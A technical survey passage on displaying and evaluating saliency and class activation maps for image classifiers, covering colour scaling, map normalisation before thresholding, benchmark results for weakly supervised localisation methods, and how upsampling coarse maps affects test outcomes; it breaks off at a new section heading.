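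The five-pixel map has scores of −6, −1, 0, 2 and 4. If it is min-max normalised and shown on a scale from blue through white to red, white falls at −1, halfway between −6 and 4. The pixel that counts slightly against the class then looks neutral, and the pixel with no influence looks pale red, as if it supported the class. Dividing by the largest absolute value instead keeps white at zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues show positive scores in green and negative scores in red, and scale the two colours separately. Zero stays black, but brightness is no longer comparable between the two colours. In the five-pixel map, 4 gets the brightest green and −6 the brightest red. On a common scale, the green pixel would have brightness 170 out of 255.

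They recommend showing experts both positive and negative scores at first, then leaving out the negative ones if they prove redundant. In the fireboat map, negative scores always appeared next to positive ones, probably because the network detects edges and the two signs fall on opposite sides of each edge. In some other images, a whole feature had negative scores and counted against the label, which a viewer would want to know.

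A pixel shown in the neutral colour can still have influence. In the difference maps Smilkov and colleagues drew for pairs of classes, grey means the two scaled scores are equal, so a grey pixel may matter a lot to both classes or to neither.

### Laying the map over the photograph

Viewers need to know which part of the photograph a score belongs to, so many displays combine the two. *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI* (2019) blends its maps with a greyscale copy of the photograph at 25 per cent. If the map is also in greyscale, the brightness of a pixel is

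0.75 × saliency + 0.25 × photograph

A pixel with a saliency of 0.5 on a white wall then has a brightness of 0.63, while a pixel with a saliency of 0.7 on a black coat has 0.53, so the less important pixel looks brighter. A coloured map reduces the problem because the greyscale photograph has no hue, so the viewer can judge saliency by hue instead of brightness.

*Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (Unofficial Google Data Science, 2017) uses the attributions as a "soft" window onto the photograph. If such a window multiplies the photograph by the scores, dark objects stay dark however important they are. The post's attributions were gradient × input, which already includes the pixel's value as a factor, so a dark pixel would be dimmed twice.

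An overlay can also obscure the photograph that a doctor wants to check. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore tried drawing outlines instead. They filled small holes in the map, removed stray specks, grouped the remaining pixels into connected regions and drew only the borders of the regions with the highest total scores. This keeps the photograph visible but hides all differences in score inside a region, and the cleaning step can delete small features.

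### How people respond to different displays

At least five studies have shown people the same attribution maps in different ways. None compared a separate scale for each image with a shared one, so the disputed question of whether lost magnitude matters to viewers remains untested.

Sundararajan and colleagues asked five ophthalmologists to diagnose diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, and then say which of two displays better supported their assessment. Two of the doctors judged each image. The first comparison used 87 images and compared unclipped maps with clipped ones, in which values were capped at the 95th percentile and those below the 30th were set to zero. The doctors preferred the unclipped maps about two to one. They said the unclipped maps missed important features more often, but the clipped maps highlighted more irrelevant ones. The researchers concluded that they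 had clipped too aggressively.

In the second comparison, on 51 images, the doctors preferred outlines to clipped maps, again by about two to one. When they rejected an outline, they usually said it had missed something important (31 of 36 cases).

These results measure preference rather than accuracy, and the two can conflict. One clipped map highlighted a notch in the retinal photograph that is unrelated to the disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that certain cameras had photographed more of certain kinds of case, and that the network had learned the connection. A doctor might reasonably consider the notch irrelevant and prefer a map that doesn't highlight it, but a developer would need to see it highlighted.

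Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, studied how well people think a map matches an object. They showed 90 people Grad-CAM maps as heatmaps, contour lines or plain masks, with 30 people per type. Each screen had nine versions of one map with different cut-offs, and participants selected all the versions that captured the object well. Most of the maps were deliberately ambiguous.

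The type of display had no significant effect on its own, but it changed how strongly people's answers depended on the actual overlap between map and object. For every 0.1 increase in overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area), people accepted about 0.8 more heatmaps and 0.4 more masks. When a map spread beyond the object, they accepted on average 3.9 heatmaps and 2.6 masks out of nine each. Viewers can disregard the dimmer areas around an object in a heatmap, but a mask shows those areas as equally important.

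The heatmaps varied in their lower limit, below which every score got the darkest colour, and their upper limit, above which every score got the brightest. The lower limit affected people's answers more, which suggests that hiding weak scores matters more than clipping strong ones when people judge whether a map covers an object. The result is weaker evidence about pixel-level maps, because Grad-CAM produces smooth patches with fewer isolated extremes to clip.

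*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 studies of how saliency maps affect people's task performance and found only two that varied how the maps were displayed. It concluded that the display seems to have a small effect, but neither study is a strong test of this.

In one of the two, *Evidence-based XAI* (Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues, 2024), sixteen physicians looked for spinal fractures in 18 X-rays with the help of a classifier and its Grad-CAM maps. One group saw the usual red-blue colouring. The other saw maps entirely in red if the classifier had found a fracture and entirely in blue if not, with stronger colour for more important areas. The group with the usual colours was 4.9 percentage points more accurate.

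The colours may not have caused the difference, because the first group read the classifier's prediction as text, while the second had to infer it from the colour. The difference is also less certain than the reported p-value of 0.001 suggests, because the calculation enlarged the sample by resampling the same 16 people. With eight physicians in each group, the reported effect size implies a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the difference is close to what chance could produce.

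In the other study, *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021), participants guessed which of two labels a network had given to an image. About 200 people saw the maps as a semi-transparent rainbow-coloured overlay, and about 200 saw photographs with the unimportant parts blurred. The two groups did not differ significantly. Even a full explanation, with maps and example images, raised correct guesses only from 49.8 to 55.0 per cent, so the display could make little difference.

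Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, later tested three colour scales on 455 people with and without visual impairments. Two were diverging scales from blue to red. The third, Cividis, runs from dark blue to yellow and was designed for people with impaired colour vision. Participants performed similarly on the tasks with all three. Visually impaired participants differed from the others in confidence and effort, and Cividis did not close these gaps and sometimes widened them.

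Cividis has no neutral colour in the middle to mark zero, so switching to it changes how zero is shown as well as how easily people can tell the colours apart. The similar performance is also hard to interpret, because the participants could barely do the task with any of the scales. On average, they gave a positive answer in 69.6 per cent of the cases where it was correct and in 66.8 per cent of those where it was wrong.

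## Normalising class activation maps before a threshold

Engineers usually train a network to locate objects using images with a box drawn around each object. Drawing boxes is slow, so researchers in weakly supervised object localisation train a network only to name what an image shows, then derive a box from its class activation map. They need hand-drawn boxes only to tune and test the method.

Bae, Noh and Kim note in *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* that most researchers follow Zhou and colleagues in drawing the box around the largest connected region above a fixed share of the map's maximum. A benchmark then compares this box with the true one by intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The box usually counts as correct if the IoU is at least 0.5.

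All images share one threshold, because without bounding boxes researchers have little basis for choosing one for each image. The raw maps have very different ranges, so researchers normalise each map first, and the choice of normalisation can determine which pixels exceed the threshold.

### Where zero ends up

Suppose the map for a photograph of a gull runs from −0.1 to 0.4, and the map for a wren from −0.4 to 0.4. The background in both photographs scores about 0, meaning it counts neither for nor against the class. Min-max normalisation moves 0 to 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 in the gull's map and to 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 in the wren's. A shared threshold of 0.3 then removes the gull's background but keeps the wren's, so the wren's box covers most of the photograph. Max normalisation leaves 0 at 0, so the same threshold removes both backgrounds.

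A min-max threshold just above 0.5 would remove the wren's background too. But in the gull's map it would remove every pixel with a raw score below 0.15, which could include much of the bird.

If a map has the minimum m and the maximum M, a threshold of τ keeps the pixels whose raw score is at least

τM + (1 − τ)m with min-max normalisation

τM with max normalisation

At τ = 0.3, the minimum has more than twice the weight of the maximum in the min-max formula. A few very low scores in one corner of an image can therefore change the box around an object elsewhere.

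Kim, Choe and colleagues found this problem in real maps in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021). Most of their maps had a negative minimum, and in some the minimum was exceptionally low. When they tested one method on bird photographs with min-max normalisation and a strict IoU requirement of 0.7, it failed on almost every image whose map had a minimum below −0.07.

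The problem arises only because the images share a threshold. Both normalisations keep the pixels within a map in the same order, so any region obtained with one can be obtained with the other by changing the threshold. A max-normalised threshold of 0.3 is equivalent to a min-max threshold of 0.44 for the gull and 0.65 for the wren.

Choosing a threshold for each image is difficult. On radar images, *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) found that the best of three thresholds differed from image to image. *Background Activation Suppression for Weakly Supervised Object Localization and Semantic Segmentation* (2023) proposes an automatic rule that thresholds each map at several levels and keeps the mask that does best on the method's own training losses. On the PASCAL VOC 2012 training images, this raised CAM's average IoU only from 48.8 to 49.5 per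 cent. The rule doesn't use the true outline and may often choose badly, so the small gain doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using the shared threshold.

### Four ways to normalise a map

Kim and colleagues compared four normalisations. In the table, F is the raw map and Pctₚ(F) is its p-th percentile. The last two columns show what a raw score of 0 becomes in the two bird maps, assuming both have a 90th percentile of 0.3 and a median of 0.04.

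| Normalisation | Formula | Zero in the gull's map | Zero in the wren's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | (F − min F) / (max F − min F) | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Max | F / max F | 0 | 0 |
| PaS, p = 90 | (F − min F) / Pctₚ(F − min F) | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| IVR, p = 50 | (F − Pctₚ(F)) / max(F − Pctₚ(F)) | −0.11 | −0.11 |

Bae and colleagues introduced PaS ("percentile as a standard for thresholding") for maps in which a few scores are extremely high. When a network responds very strongly to a monkey's head, for example, a threshold set as a share of the maximum can remove the body. In one of their examples, such a threshold kept about 23 per cent of the pixels in a sharply peaked map and 40 per cent in a flatter one. A threshold set as a share of the 90th percentile kept about 35 per cent in both.

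The formula in the paper that introduced PaS does not subtract the minimum, so activations of zero stay at zero. Kim and colleagues do subtract it, following the published code. Their version of PaS therefore has the same weakness as min-max normalisation, and it makes the background even brighter because it divides by a smaller number.

Kim and colleagues proposed IVR, or "inferior value removal", which replaces the minimum with a percentile so that a small patch of very low scores hardly affects the result. They chose the percentile for each network and dataset using separate validation images.

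### Had later methods improved on CAM?

CAM tends to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a bird's head. Five later methods change the network's training to make the map cover more of the object:

- Hide-and-Seek (HaS) hides random patches of the training images.
- ACoL uses two classifiers and hides from one the regions on which the other relies.
- SPG makes rough object masks from the network's own maps and uses them as extra training targets.
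- ADL drops the most active regions of a feature map during training.
- CutMix pastes patches from one training image into another and mixes their labels.

In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) argued that much of the steady progress in published localisation results was illusory. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, the reported share of images with both the right class and a good box had risen from 49.4 per cent for CAM to 62.3 per cent for ADL. But the papers had used different normalisations, thresholds and amounts of labelled data for tuning. The CutMix paper, for instance, describes max normalisation, but its code uses min-max.

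A fixed threshold can also favour a method just because its maps are wider. HaS and ACoL produce wider maps than CAM, so at a high threshold their boxes cover more of the object. The boxes may be equally good when each method uses its best threshold.

Choe and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison under equal conditions. They tried 30 random settings for each method, tuned all the methods on the same labelled images, applied min-max normalisation throughout and reported each method's results at its best threshold. They used three networks (VGG, Inception v3 and ResNet-50) and three datasets (CUB, ImageNet and OpenImages, a set of everyday photographs with outlined objects). Averaged over all the networks and datasets, the best of the later methods, HaS, beat CAM by only 0.2 points.

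Kim and colleagues reused the methods, networks, datasets and tuned settings, and varied the normalisation. Choe was an author of both studies. They used two measures from the earlier work:

- For CUB and ImageNet, MaxBoxAccV2 is the percentage of images with a correct box at the best shared threshold. The final score is the average for required IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.
- For OpenImages, PxAP uses the object outlines. It pools the pixels of all images, measures precision and recall at every threshold, and computes the area under the resulting curve.

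Both measures still depend on the normalisation, although Choe and colleagues described them as independent of the threshold. MaxBoxAccV2 applies its best threshold to every image. PxAP uses all thresholds, but applies each one to both the gull and the wren. With min-max normalisation, the wren's neutral background has a value of 0.5, while a part of the gull with a raw score of 0.1 has a value of 0.4. Any threshold that keeps that part of the gull therefore also keeps the wren's background.

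The table shows the average scores over the three networks. It includes all six methods for CUB and a selection for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Method | Min-max | Max | PaS | IVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | CAM | 61.13 | 62.37 | 60.23 | 64.29 |
| CUB | HaS | 60.58 | 65.37 | 58.09 | 67.85 |
| CUB | ACoL | 59.99 | 59.68 | 59.90 | 61.78 |
| CUB | SPG | 57.52 | 59.24 | 56.17 | 61.73 |
| CUB | ADL | 61.14 | 63.40 | 59.65 | 63.94 |
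| CUB | CutMix | 60.83 | 64.14 | 59.90 | 66.80 |
| ImageNet | CAM | 62.36 | 63.50 | 63.57 | 64.18 |
| ImageNet | HaS | 62.57 | 63.62 | 63.72 | 64.08 |
| ImageNet | ADL | 61.65 | 63.56 | 62.55 | 64.26 |
| OpenImages | CAM | 60.01 | 61.37 | 57.21 | 60.62 |
| OpenImages | HaS | 57.39 | 59.18 | 55.54 | 58.59 |
| OpenImages | CutMix | 59.45 | 61.32 | 57.10 | 60.36 |

On the CUB bird photographs, CAM scores slightly higher than HaS with min-max normalisation, but HaS scores 3.00 points higher with max normalisation and 3.56 points higher with IVR. These are large differences for this benchmark. On an earlier version of the box measure, CAM scored 68.8, while a blurred spot at the centre of every image, which involves no learning, scored 59.7.

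The results behind the average differed between networks. With min-max normalisation, HaS tied with CAM on VGG, led on ResNet-50 and trailed by 3.3 points on Inception v3. With max normalisation, HaS led by 5.3 points on VGG and trailed by 0.6 on Inception v3. CAM stayed ahead on Inception v3 with all four normalisations, so someone who tested only that network would have seen no change in ranking.

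Kim and colleagues chose the IVR percentile using plain CAM and then applied it to every method, so the lead under IVR doesn't come from tuning the percentile for HaS. The best percentiles for CUB were between the 45th and the 60th, where the raw scores were already positive. Zero is therefore not the best background cutoff either, which may explain why IVR beats max normalisation on CUB.

The changes on ImageNet are much smaller. CAM leads ADL by 0.71 points with min-max normalisation and trails it by 0.06 with max normalisation and 0.08 with IVR. Under max normalisation, ADL is ahead by 2.35 points on VGG but behind on the other two networks. According to the paper's text, CAM is the best method on ImageNet with min-max normalisation and ADL is the best with max normalisation, but in the table HaS is slightly ahead in both cases.

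On OpenImages, CAM has the highest score with all four normalisations, although its lead over CutMix is only 0.05 points with max normalisation. Every method scores lowest there with PaS. One likely reason is that PaS gives the top tenth of each map's pixels a value of 1 or more, so no threshold up to 1 can separate them. PxAP is higher for maps that separate pixels well over the whole range.

Kim and colleagues suggest that normalisation matters less on OpenImages because the maps' minimums vary less. With VGG, the standard deviation of the maximum was about 18 times that of the minimum on OpenImages, compared with 11 times on CUB and 12 times on ImageNet. This fits the example of the gull and the wren. If every map had the same ratio of minimum to maximum, min-max normalisation would move zero to the same value in every map, and one threshold could correct for the shift.

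### How far the earlier finding still holds

Choe and colleagues found that later methods had not clearly improved on CAM. This still holds on OpenImages and on ImageNet, where the leading methods are almost level. On the bird images, the finding depends on min-max normalisation. HaS and CutMix are clearly better than CAM under either max normalisation or IVR, and ADL is better than CAM under max normalisation.

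Kim and colleagues go further and write that all the later methods improved on CAM on the bird dataset. But in their table, ACoL and SPG score below CAM with all four normalisations, and ADL scores below it with IVR.

They have a plausible explanation for why the birds are different. Every image in the dataset shows a bird, so features that all birds share don't help the classifier tell species apart. It can rely on small details instead of most of the body, so methods that widen the map have more room to improve it.

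Choe and colleagues also tested max normalisation in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of their study, and report that it led to the "same conclusion". CutMix was the only later method to beat CAM on average across all three datasets, by 0.2 points. But on CUB, where the extended version used outlines instead of boxes, HaS went from 1.9 points below CAM to 0.5 above, and CutMix from 1.0 below to 1.1 above.

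The two studies also disagree about HaS on ImageNet with max normalisation. Choe and colleagues put it 1.1 points below CAM, while Kim and colleagues put it 0.1 above, although both used the same measure and got the same score for CAM. This difference is larger than the gaps between most of the methods, so their ranking on ImageNet is uncertain whichever normalisation we choose.

All these scores are somewhat optimistic, because the benchmark uses the test images' true boxes to find the best threshold. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) measured the effect for CAM on a ResNet-50. Choosing both the model and the threshold on validation images instead lowered the score from 70.40 to 69.20 on CUB and from 64.06 to 63.88 on ImageNet.

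### Removing negative weights

Another way to avoid the problem is to prevent negative scores from arising. In the usual networks the feature maps have no negative values, so a cell of a CAM can be negative only if some of the classifier's weights are. Bae and colleagues proposed setting these weights to zero, which they call negative weight clamping:

M(u, v) = Σₖ max(0, wₖ) · Aₖ(u, v)

They argued that negative weights often suppress parts of the object itself. For example, a feature map that responds to a cat's body may also respond to a dog's. Because its weight for "dog" is negative, it lowers the score on the dog's body. On CUB and ImageNet, they found that areas with negative weights overlapped the true boxes about as much as areas with positive weights did.

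Clamping negative weights to 0 is different from applying ReLU to the finished map. Suppose two feature maps have weights of 1 and −2, and their values on the dog's body are 3 and 2. The CAM value there is 3 − 4 = −1, which ReLU changes to 0. If the negative weight is clamped instead, the value is 3.

In the appendix to their study, Kim and colleagues combined clamping with all four normalisations. These are the results for CAM and HaS on the bird dataset:

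| Method | Min-max | Max | PaS | IVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 61.13 | 62.37 | 60.23 | 64.29 |
| CAM, weights clamped | 66.85 | 66.54 | 65.68 | 67.45 |
| HaS | 60.58 | 65.37 | 58.09 | 67.85 |
| HaS, weights clamped | 70.51 | 70.31 | 67.12 | 72.67 |

The advantage of max normalisation disappears, and min-max is slightly better. We would expect the two methods to be close, because a clamped map has no negative scores. If its lowest score is near zero, subtracting the minimum changes almost nothing.

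Clamping also makes some of the rankings more stable. HaS now leads CAM on the birds with all four normalisations, including min-max, and ADL does the same on ImageNet. On OpenImages, CutMix now overtakes CAM by 0.1 to 0.2 points with all four, so CAM's first place there depended on keeping the negative weights. These margins are too small to show that CutMix is better, though.

Clamping is an easy improvement for someone who only wants a bounding box. But the clamped map explains the classifier less completely, because it leaves out everything that lowered the class score, and its cells no longer add up to that score.

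Even a perfect explanation can fail a localisation test. Choe and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises ducks. If water is better evidence for "duck" than feet are, a correct map scores the water higher than the feet, so any threshold that keeps the feet also keeps the water. A method that scores better on bounding boxes has found more of the object, but the classifier may not have used those parts.

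### Testing every threshold

Another response is to average results over all thresholds instead of choosing one. *Region-CAM* (2025) reports localisation accuracy averaged over thresholds from 0 to 1. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, applied the same idea to pixel-level and region-based methods, using 500 photographs of skin lesions and a ResNet-18 trained to recognise melanoma.

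Aksoy normalised each map to the range from 0 to 1, applied 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and compared what remained at each one with the outline of the lesion. The final score is the area under the curve of IoU against threshold. The seven methods included XRAI, which scores whole regions using Integrated Gradients, and LIME, which hides patches of the image and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output.

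| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.2784 | 0.2331 | 0.1483 | 0.1844 |
| LIME | 0.1565 | 0.1565 | 0.1565 | 0.1409 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.1980 | 0.1095 | 0.0536 | 0.1172 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1856 | 0.1266 | 0.0671 | 0.1146 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.1425 | 0.0785 | 0.0467 | 0.0979 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.1508 | 0.0788 | 0.0412 | 0.0968 |
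| Integrated Gradients | 0.0904 | 0.0422 | 0.0200 | 0.0606 |

Aksoy computed how far the area under the curve lies above or below the IoU at a single threshold, as a percentage of that IoU. For plain Integrated Gradients, the area is 32.9 per cent below the IoU at 0.3 and 202.7 per cent above the IoU at 0.7, a difference of 235.6 percentage points. The abstract states that the choice of threshold alone can alter rankings by "over 200 percentage points", but that figure doesn't describe a change in ranking. Plain Integrated Gradients came last at all three thresholds, and its IoU fell by only 7 percentage points, from 0.0904 to 0.0200.

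Some methods in the table do change rank with the threshold. LIME is fourth at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, where it overtakes XRAI. Anyone who tested only at 0.7 would therefore have recommended LIME over XRAI. Grad-CAM overtakes the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients between 0.3 and 0.5, although the two do not differ significantly in the area under the curve.

LIME's IoU is the same at every threshold, probably because the software had already selected the most important patches, leaving maps with only two values. Aksoy attributes the constant IoU to LIME's use of image patches, but LIME normally gives each patch its own weight, and a map with many different weights would lose patches as the threshold rose. If the maps did have only two values, LIME rose in the ranking because of this earlier post-processing step, and maps with the full range of weights might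 have behaved like those of the other methods.

The area under the curve covers a range of thresholds 0.9 wide and isn't divided by that width, so a method with a constant IoU of 0.1565 scores 0.9 × 0.1565 = 0.1409. This accounts for all of the supposed 10 per cent difference between LIME's score and its IoU. It doesn't affect the ranking by area, since it lowers every method's score by the same proportion.

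Averaging over thresholds avoids choosing one arbitrarily, but the result still depends on how the scores are spread between 0 and 1. Suppose a lesion covers two pixels, which score 1 and 0.4, and everything else scores 0. The IoU is 1 for thresholds up to 0.4 and ½ above that, so its average over all thresholds is 0.70. Squaring the scores gives 1 and 0.16, which lowers the average to 0.58 even though the order of the pixels is unchanged. A few extreme pixels lower a map's average in the same way, and clipping them, as some researchers do for display, would raise it. Part of the gap between XRAI and plain Integrated Gradients could come from this difference in spread.

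Normalisation can also change how methods rank at a single threshold, because it can raise weak scores above that threshold. *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026) compared different types of prediction for outlining objects, including one that marked the object with low confidence. This type ranked last at a threshold of 0.5, which removed many of its object pixels. After min-max normalisation of each image, the same predictions ranked first.

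A measure that uses only the order of the pixels within each image avoids these effects. For example, average precision computed for each image and then averaged would be the same for min-max, max and IVR, provided that the software did not clip values at 0 or 1. PxAP is affected because it pools the pixels of all images before ranking them. The per-image measure would show whether HaS ranks the pixels of a bird photograph better than CAM does, but not where to threshold the map to get a box.

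## Enlarging coarse convolutional maps to image size

Localisation tests use boxes drawn on a photograph, but a class activation map has far fewer cells than the photograph has pixels. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 produces 7 × 7 grids, so its Grad-CAM map has 49 values. The saliency map shown to people is enlarged to image size and has 50,176. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues calculate in *CAMERAS* that interpolation supplies 99.9 per cent of these values.

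Each cell corresponds to a 32 × 32 pixel square. Nearest-neighbour copying gives every pixel in the square the cell's score, so the map looks like a mosaic. CAM, Grad-CAM and many of their successors instead use bilinear upsampling, which blends neighbouring cells into a smooth picture.

### How bilinear upsampling works

Bilinear upsampling places each cell's score at the centre of its square and fills in the values between the centres. Suppose the grid grows by a factor of s, and the pixels and cells in each direction have numbers starting from 0. Measured in cells, pixel i then lies at

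u = (i + ½) / s − ½

where a whole number is the centre of a cell. Let a be the whole part of u and p the remainder, and let b and q be the same for the other direction. The pixel's value is

(1 − p)(1 − q) · M(a, b) + p(1 − q) · M(a + 1, b) + (1 − p)q · M(a, b + 1) + pq · M(a + 1, b + 1)

where M is the grid. Beyond the outermost centres, the software repeats the scores of the edge cells.

For example, take a row of two cells with scores of 0 and 1 and enlarge it fourfold:

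| Method | Values of the eight pixels |
|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Bilinear | 0, 0, 0.125, 0.375, 0.625, 0.875, 1, 1 |

Some software also offers a version of bilinear interpolation that aligns the first and last cells with the first and last pixels. It gives 0, 0.14, 0.29, 0.43, 0.57, 0.71, 0.86 and 1, so the word "bilinear" alone doesn't specify the result.

If the cells have opposite signs, it matters whether the sign goes before or after the enlargement. These are the results for scores of −1 and +1:

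| Steps | Values of the eight pixels |
|---|---|
| Enlarge only | −1, −1, −0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Enlarge, then absolute value | 1, 1, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Absolute value, then enlarge | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Enlarge, then ReLU | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, 1 |
| ReLU, then enlarge | 0, 0, 0.125, 0.375, 0.625, 0.875, 1, 1 |

Taking absolute values after interpolation leaves a dark gap between two neighbouring cells with equal magnitudes and opposite signs. Taking them before interpolation, as FullGrad does, removes the gap. With ReLU, the positive area covers four pixels if ReLU is applied after interpolation and six if it is applied before. Nearest-neighbour copying gives the same result in either order, because each pixel depends on a single cell.

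Min-max normalisation gives almost the same map whether it is applied before or after enlargement. An isolated cell with a score of 1 has a highest pixel of 0.97 after a 32-fold enlargement, because no pixel lies exactly at the centre of the cell. Normalising afterwards stretches the 0.97 back to 1. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of networks that detect animals in aerial images, enlarges its maps bilinearly and then applies min-max normalisation.

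### Detail that the grid does not contain

A smooth map is no more precise than the coarse grid it was interpolated from, although its curved contours and bright spot seem to locate the evidence to within a few pixels. Every interpolated value lies between the lowest and highest of the surrounding cells, so the brightest spot is always at the centre of a cell. A 7 × 7 grid therefore allows only 49 positions for it, 32 pixels apart. If an object is 20 pixels wide and lies between two centres, the brightest spot can't fall on it.

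The contours depend on the interpolation and the threshold. Suppose a bird fills one of the map's 49 cells, which scores 1, and all the other cells score 0. With nearest-neighbour copying, a threshold of 20 per cent of the maximum gives a box that fits the bird exactly. With bilinear upsampling, the same threshold gives a box about 51 pixels wide instead of 32. Its IoU with the true box is about 0.39, so it fails a test that requires 0.5.

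Interpolation also determines the ranking of pixels within a cell, which affects pixel-removal tests. If a cell scores 2, its left neighbour 4 and its right neighbour 0, the cell's pixels run from about 3 at the left edge to about 1 at the right, although the network produced only one score for the whole cell.

*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (Kim, Koo and colleagues, 2020) reports crosses and rhombuses in maps enlarged by bilinear interpolation. The rhombuses come from the interpolation formula. At horizontal and vertical offsets x and y, measured in cells, from an isolated peak of height 1, the value is (1 − |x|)(1 − |y|), which is close to 1 − |x| − |y| near the peak. The contours there are therefore roughly rhombuses, whatever the shape of the object.

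### The area a cell responds to

A cell's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its value. Its width in pixels is 1 plus the sum of (k − 1) · d over all layers up to that cell, where k is the width of the layer's filter and d is the distance in image pixels between neighbouring cells in the layer's input. In VGG-16, the first two layers have filters of width 3, so the receptive field is 3 pixels wide after the first layer and 5 after the second. The first pooling layer widens it to 6 and doubles d for the layers that follow. At the last convolutional layer, the receptive field is 196 pixels wide, but each cell of the 14 × 14 map covers a square only 16 pixels wide when the map is enlarged to image size, so the receptive field has about 150 times the area of the square.

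Pixels near the middle of a receptive field usually have more influence than those at its edge. Kim and colleagues measured this for VGG-16 by averaging the gradients of the last feature map over various images. The influence closely followed a bell curve, with standard deviations of 31.8 pixels in one direction and 33.4 in the other. On that curve, only about 4 per cent of the influence comes from the cell's own 16-pixel square. Bilinear upsampling spreads a score over a square twice as wide, which accounts for only 14 per cent of the influence.

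The evidence can therefore lie outside the area the map highlights. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that in the worst case, a CAM gives no score to the pixel responsible for the prediction. It also describes maps from the segmentation network DeepLab that look like checkerboards even when the object is in one place, because the pattern reflects the shape of the receptive field.

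Kim and colleagues proposed Gaussian upsampling, which spreads each cell's score over its measured area of influence:

L(x, y) = Σᵢⱼ M(i, j) · exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2σₓ² − (y − yⱼ)² / 2σᵧ²)

Here (xᵢ, yⱼ) is the cell's position in the image and the σ values are the two standard deviations. The extra blur comes from the model, or at least from its average behaviour. The method is not meant to provide finer resolution.

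They tested their method, Extended-CAM, with Average Drop, which measures how much the classifier's confidence falls when an image is masked with its map. A smaller drop is better. On photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, the drop was 46.56 per cent for Grad-CAM and 21.89 per cent for Extended-CAM. But a wider map hides less of the photograph. When every method had to keep exactly half of the pixels, the drops were 47.94 and 39.86 per cent, so the advantage shrank from 25 points to 8.

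The remaining 8 points aren't all due to the upsampling either, since Extended-CAM also omits the ReLU and doesn't average the gradients. The formula may also help because it favours objects in the middle of a photograph. Fewer cells contribute near the edge of the image, and the formula doesn't correct for this, so a grid of identical scores comes out roughly four times as bright in the centre as in the corners.

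Grad-CAM can also highlight the wrong place before its map is enlarged. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a VGG-like network that could not use the lower part of the image. Most CAM methods still gave that part positive scores. Grad-CAM can make this error because it multiplies each feature map by the average of its gradient over all cells. Suppose a network does not use the lower half of its last feature maps, and the gradient for one of them is 1 in the upper cells and 0 in the lower ones. The average is ½, so a lower cell with an activation of 3 gets a score of 1.5 from that map.

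HiResCAM, one of the two methods in *On Thin Ice*, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and would give that cell a score of 0. It corrects the cells' scores but, despite its name, doesn't produce a finer grid when applied to the same layer, so the software still has to enlarge the map.

### How much the enlargement affects test results

Grabska-Barwińska's effect shrank by half when she switched from bilinear to "linear" upsampling. The term is puzzling because bilinear upsampling is linear interpolation in two directions. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* never defines it, but describes the operation as more prone to artefacts and more variable. Nearest-neighbour copying would fit this description because it leaves a sharp step at every cell border, so the experiment may have compared blocky maps with smooth ones.

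The switch also made her coarse maps rank below the plain gradient map, which is already the size of the image. Whether the coarse maps beat the gradient map therefore depended on how the software enlarged them.

The resolution of a map also affects randomisation tests. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues ran the cascading randomisation test on a ResNet-50 and compared maps for 1,000 ImageNet images by Spearman rank correlation. They found that Grad-CAM's maps stayed more similar under randomisation than gradient maps did, and attributed this to the interpolation, which makes the maps coarse.

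Enlarging two unrelated grids makes the correlation between them less reliable for a single image, although it does not by itself create a positive correlation on average. The rank correlation typically lies about 0.14 from 0 with 49 unrelated scores, compared with about 0.004 with 50,176 unrelated pixels.

A high average requires both maps to share something, such as strong activations in the same places, and this shared part is clearer in coarse maps. Suppose two pixel-level maps have a common pattern with a variance of 1, plus independent noise with a variance of 9. Their linear correlation is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. If the pattern is constant within each 32 × 32-pixel square, averaging over the squares reduces the noise variance to 9 / 1,024 and raises the correlation to 0.99. A method that works on coarse cells can therefore look less sensitive to the weights than one that works on pixels.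 Averaging all the maps over the same squares before comparing them would remove much of this difference.

Smoothness helps Grad-CAM in the remove-and-retrain test, although it counts against a map in another test. Khakzar and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with PruneGrad, which removes the neurons that contribute least to a prediction and takes the gradient of the remaining network. PruneGrad's maps were finer but did not beat Grad-CAM's. A version of PruneGrad that computes the scores in a hidden layer and enlarges them did beat Grad-CAM. Khakzar and colleagues suspect that the interpolated maps covered objects completely, while the grainy ones left gaps.

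### Running the network on larger images

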